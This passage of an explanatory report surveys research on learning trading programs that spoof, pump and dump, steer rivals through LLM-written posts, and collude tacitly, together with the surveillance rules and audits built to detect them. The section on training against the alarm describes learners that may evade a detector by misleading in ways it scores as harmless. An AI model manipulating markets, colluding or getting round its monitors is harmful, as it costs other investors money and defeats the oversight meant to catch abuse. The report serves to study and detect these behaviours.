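The data contained about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. In the fifth of the data that Byrd held back for testing, the recogniser missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest ones. It used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. These error rates are very low, but every spoofing example came from some version of the same hand-written program, so the test is weak evidence of how the recogniser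 would handle a different spoofer.

A learner then replaced the spoofer. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. It could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the market, sell its shares, cancel or refresh its waiting orders, or do nothing. Each of these actions is legitimate by itself. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange, with no term specifically for spoofing.

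After ten simulated days of training, the learner earned between $24,000 and $121,000 a day on average, depending on the size of its bids. The recogniser gave its actions an average score of 0.755. A restricted version, which could neither place waiting bids nor cancel orders, earned $405 a day and scored almost zero. The unrestricted learner also had rare but enormous losses, which Byrd suggests probably occurred when another trader filled its bids.

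### Training against the alarm

Byrd next used the recogniser to change what the learner learned. One version multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the recogniser's score. If a sale earned $1,000 after a sequence that scored 0.9, it counted as $100 in training. Another version left the rewards unchanged and made the learner less likely to choose any action that would raise the score.

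| Program | Average daily profit | Average recogniser score | Average daily result of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

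Byrd concludes that the last two learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The right-hand column makes it hard to share his confidence. Honest programs in this market earned around $500 a day and cost the fast traders less than $2,000, but these two earned forty times as much while the fast traders lost more than $80,000.

The trained agents may have spoofed less often, or they may have learned to mislead the fast traders in ways that the recogniser scores as harmless. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts as spoofing only what the recogniser scores highly. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser can identify. A firm that trains a system against its own detector should therefore keep a second, different detector for checking the result.

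### Built in or discovered

Other experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the researcher supplied. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its trader manipulative actions to choose from. The trader moves across a small grid towards a target level of growth, and a shortage of willing counterparties blocks one square. Every honest purchase or sale has a manipulative version that can shift the blockage. When both versions cost the same, manipulation was among the best actions in most positions. Honest trading became best in every position when fines raised the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, but not when manipulation was made to succeed only half the time or one time in ten.

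Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, also built the fake orders into the strategy and found that an investor relies on them less as the fine increases. Models like these can help a regulator think about penalties, but they cannot show whether a program would learn to spoof on its own.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, gave the program no strategy. The program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable candidates from each generation, combines them and alters them at random. Each candidate was a list of 800 moves: buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The search took 15 million runs of a simulated market with 900 other traders. Following the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, waited while trend-following traders pushed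 the price higher, and then sold. This strategy, which the program discovered itself, is a pump-and-dump.

Mizuta then repeated the search on a fixed series of prices that the program's trades could not affect. This is called backtesting, and it is how firms usually evaluate trading programs. The manipulation disappeared, and the winning list mostly bought the share while it was cheap. A learner can find this kind of manipulation only if its training includes the market's reaction to its own trades. Training a program only on past prices prevents it from learning this kind of manipulation, but also gives it no experience of its own price impact, which a firm with large orders wants it to manage.

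Mizuta ran the complete search only once, against simulated traders that used the same random numbers every time. This is enough to show that such a search can discover manipulation, which was Mizuta's aim, but not to estimate how often it would.

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) analyzes the problem mathematically, so its result does not depend on one particular learner. The market maker can place small or large waiting orders on either side of the book, trade immediately, or do nothing, and the model penalizes it for holding a large position. Spoofing emerges, without being one of the available actions, if the best strategy is to place a large order on one side and follow it with an order on the other.

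*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) proves that, for some range of penalties, any learner that reaches the best strategy will spoof if two conditions hold. First, a large order must tilt the book. Second, a waiting sell order must be more likely to fill than a waiting buy order when the book is heavy with buy orders, and less likely when it is heavy with sell orders. These conditions held for all six shares examined in Nasdaq data from April 2023. An Apple sell order had a 44% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was heavy with sell orders and a 58% chance when it was heavy with buy orders. For Intel, the chance rose from 10% to 24%.

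The best strategy spoofs more often when the penalty for holding large positions is lower, so an ordinary risk setting can determine whether the program manipulates. Cartea and colleagues also found cases where the strategy does better if the large order fills, because the trader can then resell at a profit. The American ban on spoofing requires intent to cancel, so it probably would not cover such orders, even though they skew the book in the same way.

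### Influence through social media posts

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a learner that could influence a rival with words as well as orders. At each turn, the learner chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to be about the stock. A language model then wrote a social media post expressing that sentiment. The rival program read a sample of posts, classified their mood, and traded in the same direction. The learner's only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio.

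The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. The learner averaged about $533 per session when it could not post and $803 when it could, a rise of 50%. Byrd concludes that the learner had learned to steer its rival.

The evidence for this is weak. The rival's losses grew by 14%, but only from about $17 to $20, so very little of the learner's extra $270 came directly from the rival. The learner may have profited from price movements that the rival's orders caused, but its results also varied by well over $1,000 from session to session for most of the securities. Both averages come from the data the learner trained on. In an earlier test without the rival, its average profit dropped from more than $500 on the training hour to $20 on a later half-hour. If the effect is real, it would complicate surveillance, because the learner's orders could look normal while the misleading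 signal was in the posts.

### What surveillance looks for

A high cancellation rate is the most obvious sign of spoofing, but a poor one by itself. When Apple's order book was balanced in April 2023, traders on Nasdaq placed about seven buy orders a second and cancelled about six, according to figures from Cartea and colleagues. Surveillance systems therefore look for cancellations together with one-sided depth (an unusual quantity of orders on one side of the book) and a completed trade by the same trader on the other side.

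Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, turn this into exact rules. Their basic spoofing alert needs a cancelled order that meets all of these conditions:

- It was at least three times the typical quantity waiting at the best prices.
- It was within three ticks of the best price on its side, a tick being the smallest possible price step.
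- Others had filled less than 10% of it.
- The trader cancelled it within 180 seconds.
- The trader completed a trade on the opposite side while it was waiting.

The alert would go off for the spoofer in the first order book, who bid for 5,000 shares at $9.99, sold 400 shares and then cancelled the bid. The best prices had 400 and 300 shares waiting, so the typical quantity was 350 and the threshold was 1,050. The bid was above that threshold and one tick from the best price, and the spoofer sold the 400 shares while the bid was waiting.

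Another rule covers layering, in which a trader spreads the misleading orders over at least three prices. It has no distance limit, so it doesn't exclude orders like Sarao's that sit several price levels from the best offer. A third rule adds up groups of smaller orders, and a fourth catches self-trading.

The sequence of a trader's actions matters as much as the actions themselves. In Byrd's example, a trader who buys, places several bids, sells and then cancels the bids appears to be spoofing. The same actions in a different sequence may be innocent. A detector must therefore link orders from the same trader, which public data rarely allow because they are anonymous.

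*Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) describes an attempt to detect spoofing in live cryptocurrency markets from order data alone. The method looks for cancelled orders near the best price, followed by a rise in volatility. Its thresholds picked out an alleged spoof on the Kraken exchange on 9 March 2020 but missed some of the orders, which the researchers then marked by hand. No court or regulator has confirmed that it was a spoof.

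Waiting for a cancellation also means the alert comes after the damage. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a check that runs on each order as it arrives and takes less than 100 microseconds, which is fast enough for live use. The check estimates whether a trader could expect to gain by using such an order to mislead the market. It identifies only an opportunity to manipulate, and an honest trader may have another reason to place the same order.

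As of 2026, exchanges and regulators publish little about their systems' thresholds and error rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with these research tools. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, produces a Potential Manipulation Report as part of its supervision across share markets, and Byrd cites the report for its definition of spoofing. Order records have also led to many successful cases. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone, including a record settlement of $920 million. But spoofing across two exchanges is harder to detect, and Cartea and colleagues warn that several learning market makers may profit from one another's large orders, which makes the pattern harder to attribute to any one of them.

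The alerts can also reveal accidents. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as traders with legitimate tasks. Every alert was for self-trading. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when it acted as a market maker with no preventive checks and no reminder about conduct. A check that rejected such orders in advance stopped the self-trading, but the full set of checks reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%.

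### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10 million sequences of orders, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 99% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. That gives 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, analysts will spend nearly 1,700 hours finding the 99 abusive sequences.

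Because abuse is rare, a detector can look much better in a laboratory than in use. About 99.8% of the alerts from Byrd's recogniser were correct, but 3.2% of its test sequences were spoofing. If only 100 in 10 million sequences were spoofing, the same error rates would produce about 700 false alerts and 100 real ones, so only one alert in eight would be correct.

Grouping alerts by trader helps separate abuse from false alerts. If 1,000 traders each account for 10,000 of the sequences, an honest trader will collect about ten false alerts, while a trader responsible for all 100 abusive sequences will collect about 109 alerts and stand out. A program that has learned a profitable trick is likely to repeat it, so grouping should work well for detecting self-taught spoofing.

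Some firms draw more false alerts than others. Nandi and colleagues tested a learned detector that caught all 2,400 manipulative episodes in one set of trials but also flagged 15% of a large, honest market maker's sessions. A firm like that would be near the top of the list every day, and analysts would soon learn to ignore its alerts, as Citigroup's trader ignored his pop-up warnings.

Detection is easier for the trading firm than for the regulator because the firm can examine one program at a time. If that program has learned to spoof, a large share of its order sequences will be abusive, and even a mediocre detector will flag it far more often than one that doesn't spoof. The best time to run this check is before the program reaches a live market.

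### Whether simulated markets make manipulation too easy

These programs probably succeeded in large part because their victims were so easy to fool. The fast traders in Byrd's 2022 market followed a fixed rule and kept losing money without ever changing it. The learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs took at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long. In Mizuta's market, ordinary traders could give past price trends up to 100 times as much weight as the share's underlying value. The market of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no other traders at all, only a formula that permits a profit from manipulation.

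But real traders do respond to the balance of the order book. Nandi and colleagues measured the response for five shares on Nasdaq on 21 June 2012. They used an imbalance score that runs from −1, when all the waiting orders are to sell, to 1, when all are to buy. For Microsoft, a one-point rise in the score went with a price rise of 0.48 half-spreads over the next second. For Intel the figure was 0.35. For Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were several ticks wide, it was at most 0.03. A spoofer would have had much more scope to move the price of Microsoft or Intel than of the other three.

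They also tested ABIDES, the simulator behind Byrd's experiment, in a standard configuration. Displaying orders that raised the imbalance by 0.15 moved the price by 0.09 half-spreads after one second, close to the 0.07 predicted from the Microsoft data. Raising the imbalance by 0.50 moved the price no further, although the prediction was 0.24. Over one second, at least, displayed orders moved the simulated price about as much as, or less than, they would be expected to move the price of a real share of this type.

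But these measurements are correlations, and a fake imbalance may move the price less than a real one, which often reflects real demand. Cartea and colleagues' Nasdaq results have the same weakness, since they first assumed that a large order always tilts the book. When they relaxed this assumption, the conditions still held for most of their shares if the order failed to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it could fail only 4% to 20% of the time, depending on how often the program acted.

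The best evidence that live markets are vulnerable comes from human traders, such as Sarao, who kept spoofing for years. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange that used data identifying each trader and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits. Another study found spoofing in Taiwan's futures market, where it increased volatility and the bid-ask spread.

Nobody has demonstrated that a learner would find the same tricks in a live market, where every failed experiment costs money. Cartea and colleagues expect firms to do most or all of their training offline for this reason. If they do, a learner would be most likely to pick up manipulation in the firm's own simulator, where the firm can record every order and repeat the run as often as it likes.

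## Learning traders that collude without communicating

Unlike spoofers or pump-and-dumpers, informed traders who tacitly collude may leave no unusual orders in the records, because they do harm by trading less than they would in competition. The main evidence that learning programs can end up colluding this way comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). All of the trading in that study took place in a simulated market built on the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

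### The Kyle market

Kyle's market has three kinds of participant. Informed traders know what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of the orders and sets the price, but sees only the net total of buys and sells. If the total is large and positive, informed traders may have good news, or noise traders may just happen to be buying. The market maker cannot tell which, so it raises the price by less than it would if it knew the news was good.

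With two informed traders, the pricing rule is

*p* = *λ*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*)

Here *p* is how far the price rises above the asset's average value, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the informed traders' orders, and *u* is the noise traders' order, which averages zero. The number *λ* is how much each unit ordered moves the price. If the asset is worth *v* more than its average value, the first trader earns (*v* − *p*)*x*₁.

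A trader's intensity is its order divided by *v*, so a trader with an intensity of 0.71 buys 0.71 units when it knows that the asset is worth $1 more than average. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives benchmarks for a market where noise varies as much as the asset's value and the pricing rule stays fixed (*λ* is about 0.47). Each trader has an intensity of 0.71 in the competitive benchmark and 0.53 in a cartel that maximises joint profit. The table shows the case where the asset is worth $1 more than average.

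| | Orders | Average price rise | Profit per unit | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 and 0.71 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0.236 and $0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 and 0.53 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.265 and $0.265 |
| One trader breaks ranks | 0.80 and 0.53 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.298 and $0.199 |

Both traders earn more when they both trade less, because each unit one trader buys raises the price the other pays, a cost each ignores when competing. If both cut their orders by a quarter from the competitive level, the profit on each unit rises by half, so each trader earns 9/8 of the competitive profit (3/4 × 3/2).

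The last row shows why cartels tend to fall apart. If one trader returns to large orders while the other keeps its orders small, the first earns an eighth more than in the cartel and the second earns a quarter less. The cartel can last only if something makes returning to large orders unattractive or the traders fail to notice that it is profitable.

The cartel's advantage is slightly larger because the pricing rule is fixed. If the market maker adjusted to the smaller orders, it would move the price more per unit, and the advantage would shrink to about 6%.

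### What Dou, Goldstein and Ji added

Dou and colleagues had the informed traders meet repeatedly. Each period brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value is revealed at the end of the period. Both traders know that value exactly in advance.

The market also has "information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk or private investors following chart patterns, who ignore news and buy more when the price is below the long-run average. If there are many of them, the market maker can pass most of its purchases on to them, and it sets the price mainly to balance the orders. If there are few, it focuses on estimating the true value. The market maker also learns by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods.

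The researchers then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, the method behind Byrd's self-taught spoofer. Each program keeps its estimates of long-run profit in a table, with one entry for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the present true value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade the program updates one of them:

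new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate in the next situation)

The weight on new experience, *α*, was 0.01, and the discount on future profit, *ρ*, was 0.95. Suppose the estimate for an order size is 1,000 and the best estimate in the next situation is also 1,000. A profit of 50 leaves the estimate at 1,000, while a loss of 250 lowers it to 997.

Most of the time the program picks the order size with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random, though less often as training goes on. The program isn't given the pricing rule or told that it has a rival. But an order that tends to lead to a bad situation in the next period gets a lower estimate, so retaliation can still make the program less likely to choose that order.

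### Punishment triggered by prices

In markets with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned to hold back in roughly these steps:

1. At first both programs choose mostly at random. Large orders do best against a random rival, so their estimates rise.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs send large orders. The price moves strongly towards the true value, profits shrink, and the estimates for large orders gradually fall.
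3. After periods when the price moved only moderately, small orders eventually come out ahead. Both programs start sending them, which keeps the next price move moderate too, so the same situation keeps coming back and the profits stay high.
4. After a strong price move, large orders are still the best choice. If one program trades heavily, the resulting price leads both to trade heavily in the next period, and both earn less.

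The fourth step works as a punishment, although neither program has identified a culprit. Economists had already described similar human cartels, whose members cannot see one another's actions and instead watch the price for signs of cheating.

Dou and colleagues tested whether the trained programs behaved this way. They first disturbed the price with an extra noise order. The programs did not react when the order was 0.25% of the size of an average informed order. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traded more heavily in the next period. The increase was similar at all three sizes, as expected if the reaction depended on crossing a threshold.

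In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. That program gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded heavily and lost.

In the most convincing test, the programs could not observe the last price, and their extra profit disappeared completely. If they had been holding back for some reason unrelated to monitoring the price, some of that profit should have remained.

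### Bad luck that lasts

With more noise, or with few information-insensitive investors, the programs still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose a program values a large order at 1,000 and a small one at 999. It sends the large order just as noise traders happen to buy, and the high price costs it 250. Its estimate for the large order drops to 997, so it switches to small orders. It will now try the large order again only by random choice, so its estimate may stay too low for a very long time.

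If the noise traders had sold instead, the program might have earned 350 and raised the estimate to 1,003. It would then have kept sending large orders, and ordinary results would soon have corrected the estimate. An estimate lowered by bad luck tends to persist because the program stops sending the orders that would correct it. Unfavorable noise reduces the profit on large orders most, so the program gives those up.

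Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers. Both programs develop the same bias and earn more as a result. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily, it made a profit and its rival did not respond.

Tran and Yu found the same restraint in their own Q-learners. It disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not sent. This supports the explanation, because a program that learns about every order size has no neglected estimates.

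### When each mechanism appears, and who pays

Collusion through price triggers works only if prices show what the other trader did. Heavy noise hides this, and so does a shortage of information-insensitive investors. When there are few such investors, the market maker tries harder to infer the true value from the orders, so informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid revealing it, and noise again accounts for most of the price movement.

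The researchers scored profits on a scale from 0, the competitive benchmark, to 1, a perfect cartel. With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, the programs scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. As noise increased, the score first fell, because the price triggers worked less well, and then rose again as the learning bias became dominant. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarizes the pattern as collusion when noise is low or high, but not at intermediate levels.

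The next table gives average profits and losses per period. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Information-insensitive investors | Noise level | Mechanism | Each program | Information-insensitive investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | Price trigger | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many | 100 | Learning bias | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | Learning bias | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
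| Few | 2 | Learning bias | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because informed traders profit from less informed ones even when they compete. In the first row, two competing programs would have earned about 49 each, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108 lost.

The damage to prices may matter more. In the fixed-rule example, competition moves the price two thirds of the way to the true value and a cartel moves it only halfway, so everyone who relies on the price gets a worse estimate. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. A full cartel would cut that ratio by 44% in the fixed-rule example. In their simulations, more collusion also went with lower liquidity and larger pricing errors, whichever mechanism caused the collusion.

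### Nothing for compliance staff to find

Competition authorities usually prove collusion with evidence of communication or shared intent. According to Goldstein, they rely on such evidence because the prevailing view is that people struggle to sustain collusion without talking to each other. Compliance staff therefore search emails, chats and phone records.

The programs in these experiments exchanged no messages. Each program received only values, prices and its own profits, and was instructed to earn as much as possible. An investigator who opened a program's table would find thousands of profit estimates and no mention of a rival. Surveillance rules for spoofing would not flag the programs' orders either, because the orders were real, modest in size and in the direction that the programs' information justified.

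High profits are weak evidence of collusion. To interpret them, a manager would have to know what the program would have earned in competition, which depends on the noise and on the rival's information. The researchers could calculate those earnings only because they had built the market.

A firm could still find the learning bias by having its program occasionally send larger orders and recording the results. The larger orders would earn more, so the firm would have a selfish reason to correct the program. If price triggers were causing the restraint instead, the same experiment would lose money once the rival reacted, and the manager might reasonably conclude that the program had been right to hold back. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether the rival's response enforces the restraint.

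Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this isn't collusion, because the word means a secret agreement and nobody agreed to anything. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would in competition while each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They accept that a stricter definition from earlier research might exclude the learning bias. Brown's objection is somewhat persuasive there, since two programs that underrate large orders are making the same mistake rather than cooperating. It is weaker for the price triggers, which work like a cartel's threats. Either way, the result is much the same for the investors on the other side of the trades.

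### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learners above only react to their current situation. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes work with Goldstein and Ji on programs that plan by predicting how today's orders will affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

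This simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so. After good news, the planning programs carry out a pump-and-dump at the trend followers' expense, together driving the price above the asset's true value and then selling. They can also do the reverse and profit from an exaggerated fall.

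Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on restraint. Once the price is high, each program would do best to sell before the others, so the plan can collapse just before it becomes profitable. And if one program deviates and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. When trend following was strong, the programs nevertheless learned, without communicating, a more elaborate set of price triggers that kept them coordinated. Goldstein reports that the ordinary, reactive Q-learners did not trade this way.

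A single program ran Mizuta's pump-and-dump, so an investigator could have found the whole scheme in one trader's records. Here several firms' programs would share the scheme, and each firm could truthfully say that its program had bought after good news and sold when the price was too high. The price swing would be easier to see than restrained trading, but also easier to blame on excited investors.

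### Language models in double auctions

LLM agents could collude in a different way, because their training text already describes cartels. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied them as sellers in a continuous double auction, the arrangement behind an order book. In each simulated hour, each seller wrote a reflection on events and a plan. Another language model then judged from this text whether the seller was trying to coordinate with the others to distort the market. It scored the coordination from 1 to 4, classed it as overt or tacit, and picked out supporting phrases, including any about retaliation or the risk of being caught by regulators.

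Tran and Yu cite the study as evidence that LLM agents coordinate in auctions. But the scores depend on what the sellers wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its actions.

Prices are not a reliable guide either, because LLM agents may simply trade badly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's classic 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. Under perfect competition, they would make six trades at $2.00. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

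| Traders | Average price | Number of trades | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |

With Gemini, the average price was 12% above the competitive level, which might look like collusion among sellers. With GPT-5.4, it was 9% below, which collusion could explain only if buyers were colluding. The GPT-5.4 result is explained better, and more simply, by its agents improving their offers a cent at a time and often never reaching a deal. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices and gradual undercutting are weaker evidence of collusion among LLM agents than economists would normally assume.

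*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, achieved nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. A study of collusion among LLM agents therefore needs to compare their trading with how the same agents trade when they have no chance to collude, not just with the textbook competitive price.

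### How far the results carry over to real markets

The Q-learners needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge. At one period a second, day and night, that would take between 231 days and about 1,600 years. That rules out learning in a live market, but Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets.

In these experiments the two programs learned together, each adapting to the other over millions of periods. Rival firms would train their programs separately, in different simulators, and the programs would trade against each other only in the live market. These experiments don't show whether price triggers learned against one opponent would work against another. The learning bias should survive separate training more easily, since it doesn't depend on the rival's response.

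Newer methods may also learn to collude in far less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests a more advanced learner in a simulated market for goods. In some runs, it learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, which takes about a million periods in that market. The newer method can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices, whereas a Q-learner has to learn about each price separately. The test did not involve financial trading.

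The number of traders is another limit. The main experiments had two informed programs, and the researchers tried up to nine. From four onwards, the profit score fell and prices became more informative as they added programs. Many real markets have more than nine well-informed firms, though some specialised ones have only a few.

The simulated market was also unusually stable. The distributions of values and noise never changed, and the researchers counted a run as finished only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. In a real market, new traders, new rules or a crisis would keep interrupting the learning.

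The price triggers also needed very little noise. In the low-noise case, an informed program's typical order was around 100 units, while the noise orders had a standard deviation of 0.1. Price triggers were the main mechanism only up to a noise level of about 3 units. The learning bias is therefore the more likely danger in an ordinary, noisy market.

Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over better for programs than for people, because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learner, but its behaviour still depends on the market it learned in, and a real market differs from the laboratory market in the ways just described.

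*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites empirical evidence of algorithmic collusion outside finance, including profit margins that rose gradually, as they would if the programs were learning. None of the trading studies identifies a case in a live financial market. Reinforcement learning is used in live markets, and Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it. But Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet look for collusion among learning programs in market records.

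## An audit that makes one trader break ranks

Two trading programs that both hold back may be enforcing a cartel, following the same habit or making the same mistake. Market records can't show which, because enforcement depends on how a trader would respond if its rival traded harder, and in a stable cartel the rival never does. In October 2026 Tran and Yu published an audit that tests this response. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to break ranks, and compare its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. They ran the audit on Q-learning programs and LLM agents in two simulated markets, the Kyle market and a game in which firms set prices.

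### Why an index cannot show collusion

Most studies of collusion report an index from 0 to 1, like Dou and colleagues' profit score. For the Kyle market, Tran and Yu define it as

Δ = (*B* − *B*ᴺ) / (*B*ᶜ − *B*ᴺ)

*B* is the two traders' combined intensity, *B*ᴺ is its value if they compete, and *B*ᶜ is its value if they act as a cartel. Both benchmarks depend on the market's depth, *s*, which is the volume of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. In a deeper market each order moves the price less, so sensible traders order more. With two traders, *B*ᴺ is 1.41*s* and *B*ᶜ is 1.06*s*.

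Now suppose both traders always order exactly the asset's value, so each buys one unit if it is worth $1 more than average and two units if it is worth $2 more. Their combined intensity is 2 in every market.

| Depth | Combined intensity | Competitive benchmark | Cartel | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.2 |

At depth 1 the pair appears to trade more aggressively than competitors would, and at depth 2 it appears more restrained than a cartel, although neither trader has changed its behaviour. For any two traders who each order a fixed *b* units per dollar of value, the index at depth *s* equals 4 × (1 − 1.41*b*/*s*). A researcher could therefore make this pair score anything from a large negative number to almost 4 by choosing the depth.

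Tran and Yu trained a small language model that learned exactly this rule. In separate training runs, it scored −1.62 at depth 1 and 1.18 at depth 2. Profits were no better a guide. At depth 2, the pair earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn, yet neither trader reacted to the other.

Traders can also score like a cartel by making mistakes. Two traders run by Mistral-7B, an open model, scored 1.07 at depth 1 while losing nearly four times as much as competing traders would have earned. Their orders averaged about the right size for a cartel, so the losses must have come from individual orders that were badly wrong.

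### The four tests

The audit is easier to follow in the pricing game, where two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 a unit. Each firm sets a price every period. The cheaper firm sells more, but the other still makes some sales. The competitive price is about $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, is about $1.93.

The central test runs two copies of this market, each with every agent's history and notes. In one copy, a firm cuts its price for a single period, and then both copies continue. Both use the same random draws, including those that a language model uses to choose its words, so any later difference comes from the cut. Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and one cuts to $1.63. If the rival then charges $1.63 in that copy and $1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1 per unit of price cut.

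Even a firm that cares only about this period's profit will lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a competitor cuts, because charging less is more profitable when a competitor does. Tran and Yu therefore look for a rival that responds by more than this and a deviator that ends up no better off for having cut its price. In the trading market, the deviator trades more aggressively instead of cutting its price, and a trader that cares only about this period's profit does not respond.

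The two copies match less closely when the model runs on someone else's computers. In a check with no forced deviation, the rivals in the two copies gave identical answers 94% to 98% of the time with a model on the researchers' own machines, but 23% to 45% of the time with an OpenAI model reached over the internet. The mismatches make those results noisier but don't bias them towards either verdict.

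Placebos are agents that cannot collude, either because they trade alone or because they care only about the current period. They show how agents behave without collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer inferred punishment among language models partly from firms' tendency to follow a rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found that agents told to ignore future profits, which had no reason to punish anyone, showed this tendency twice as strongly as the earlier study's GPT-4 agents. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, similarly require, in their definition of tacit collusion, that short-sighted agents could not sustain it.

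A placebo can also show that a trader is responding to the prompt's wording rather than to an actual rival. A lone trader run by Qwen3-8B, another open model, raised its intensity by 0.30 when the prompt mentioned that others might be informed. Adding a real informed rival changed its intensity by only −0.07, which is within the margin of error. In theory, a rival should have lowered it from 1 to 0.71.

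Researchers can detect fixed rules like the one in the worked example by changing the market's scale. If they multiply every price and cost by ten, or change the volume of noise, the index should stay the same for any agents in equilibrium, whether they compete or collude. The index for pairs of Qwen3-8B traders went from −5.10 at depth 0.5 to 1.37 at depth 2, so the traders were hardly adjusting to the market. A steady index is weaker evidence, since a simple rule can also happen to scale correctly.

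Researchers test whether the audit can detect punishment by running it on positive controls, which are agents they know will punish. It caught Qwen3-8B traders instructed to punish a rival that traded too much, but only when they could see the rival's orders. Their response was 0.34 with those orders visible and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, when they saw only the total order flow. In the second case, noise kept triggering punishments when nobody had broken ranks, and the traders' combined intensity rose from the agreed 0.70 to 0.97. Most real markets are similarly anonymous, so a null result there is weaker evidence against collusion, although traders who mistake noise for cheating this often would also struggle to hold a cartel together.

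### Q-learners punish on price but not in trading

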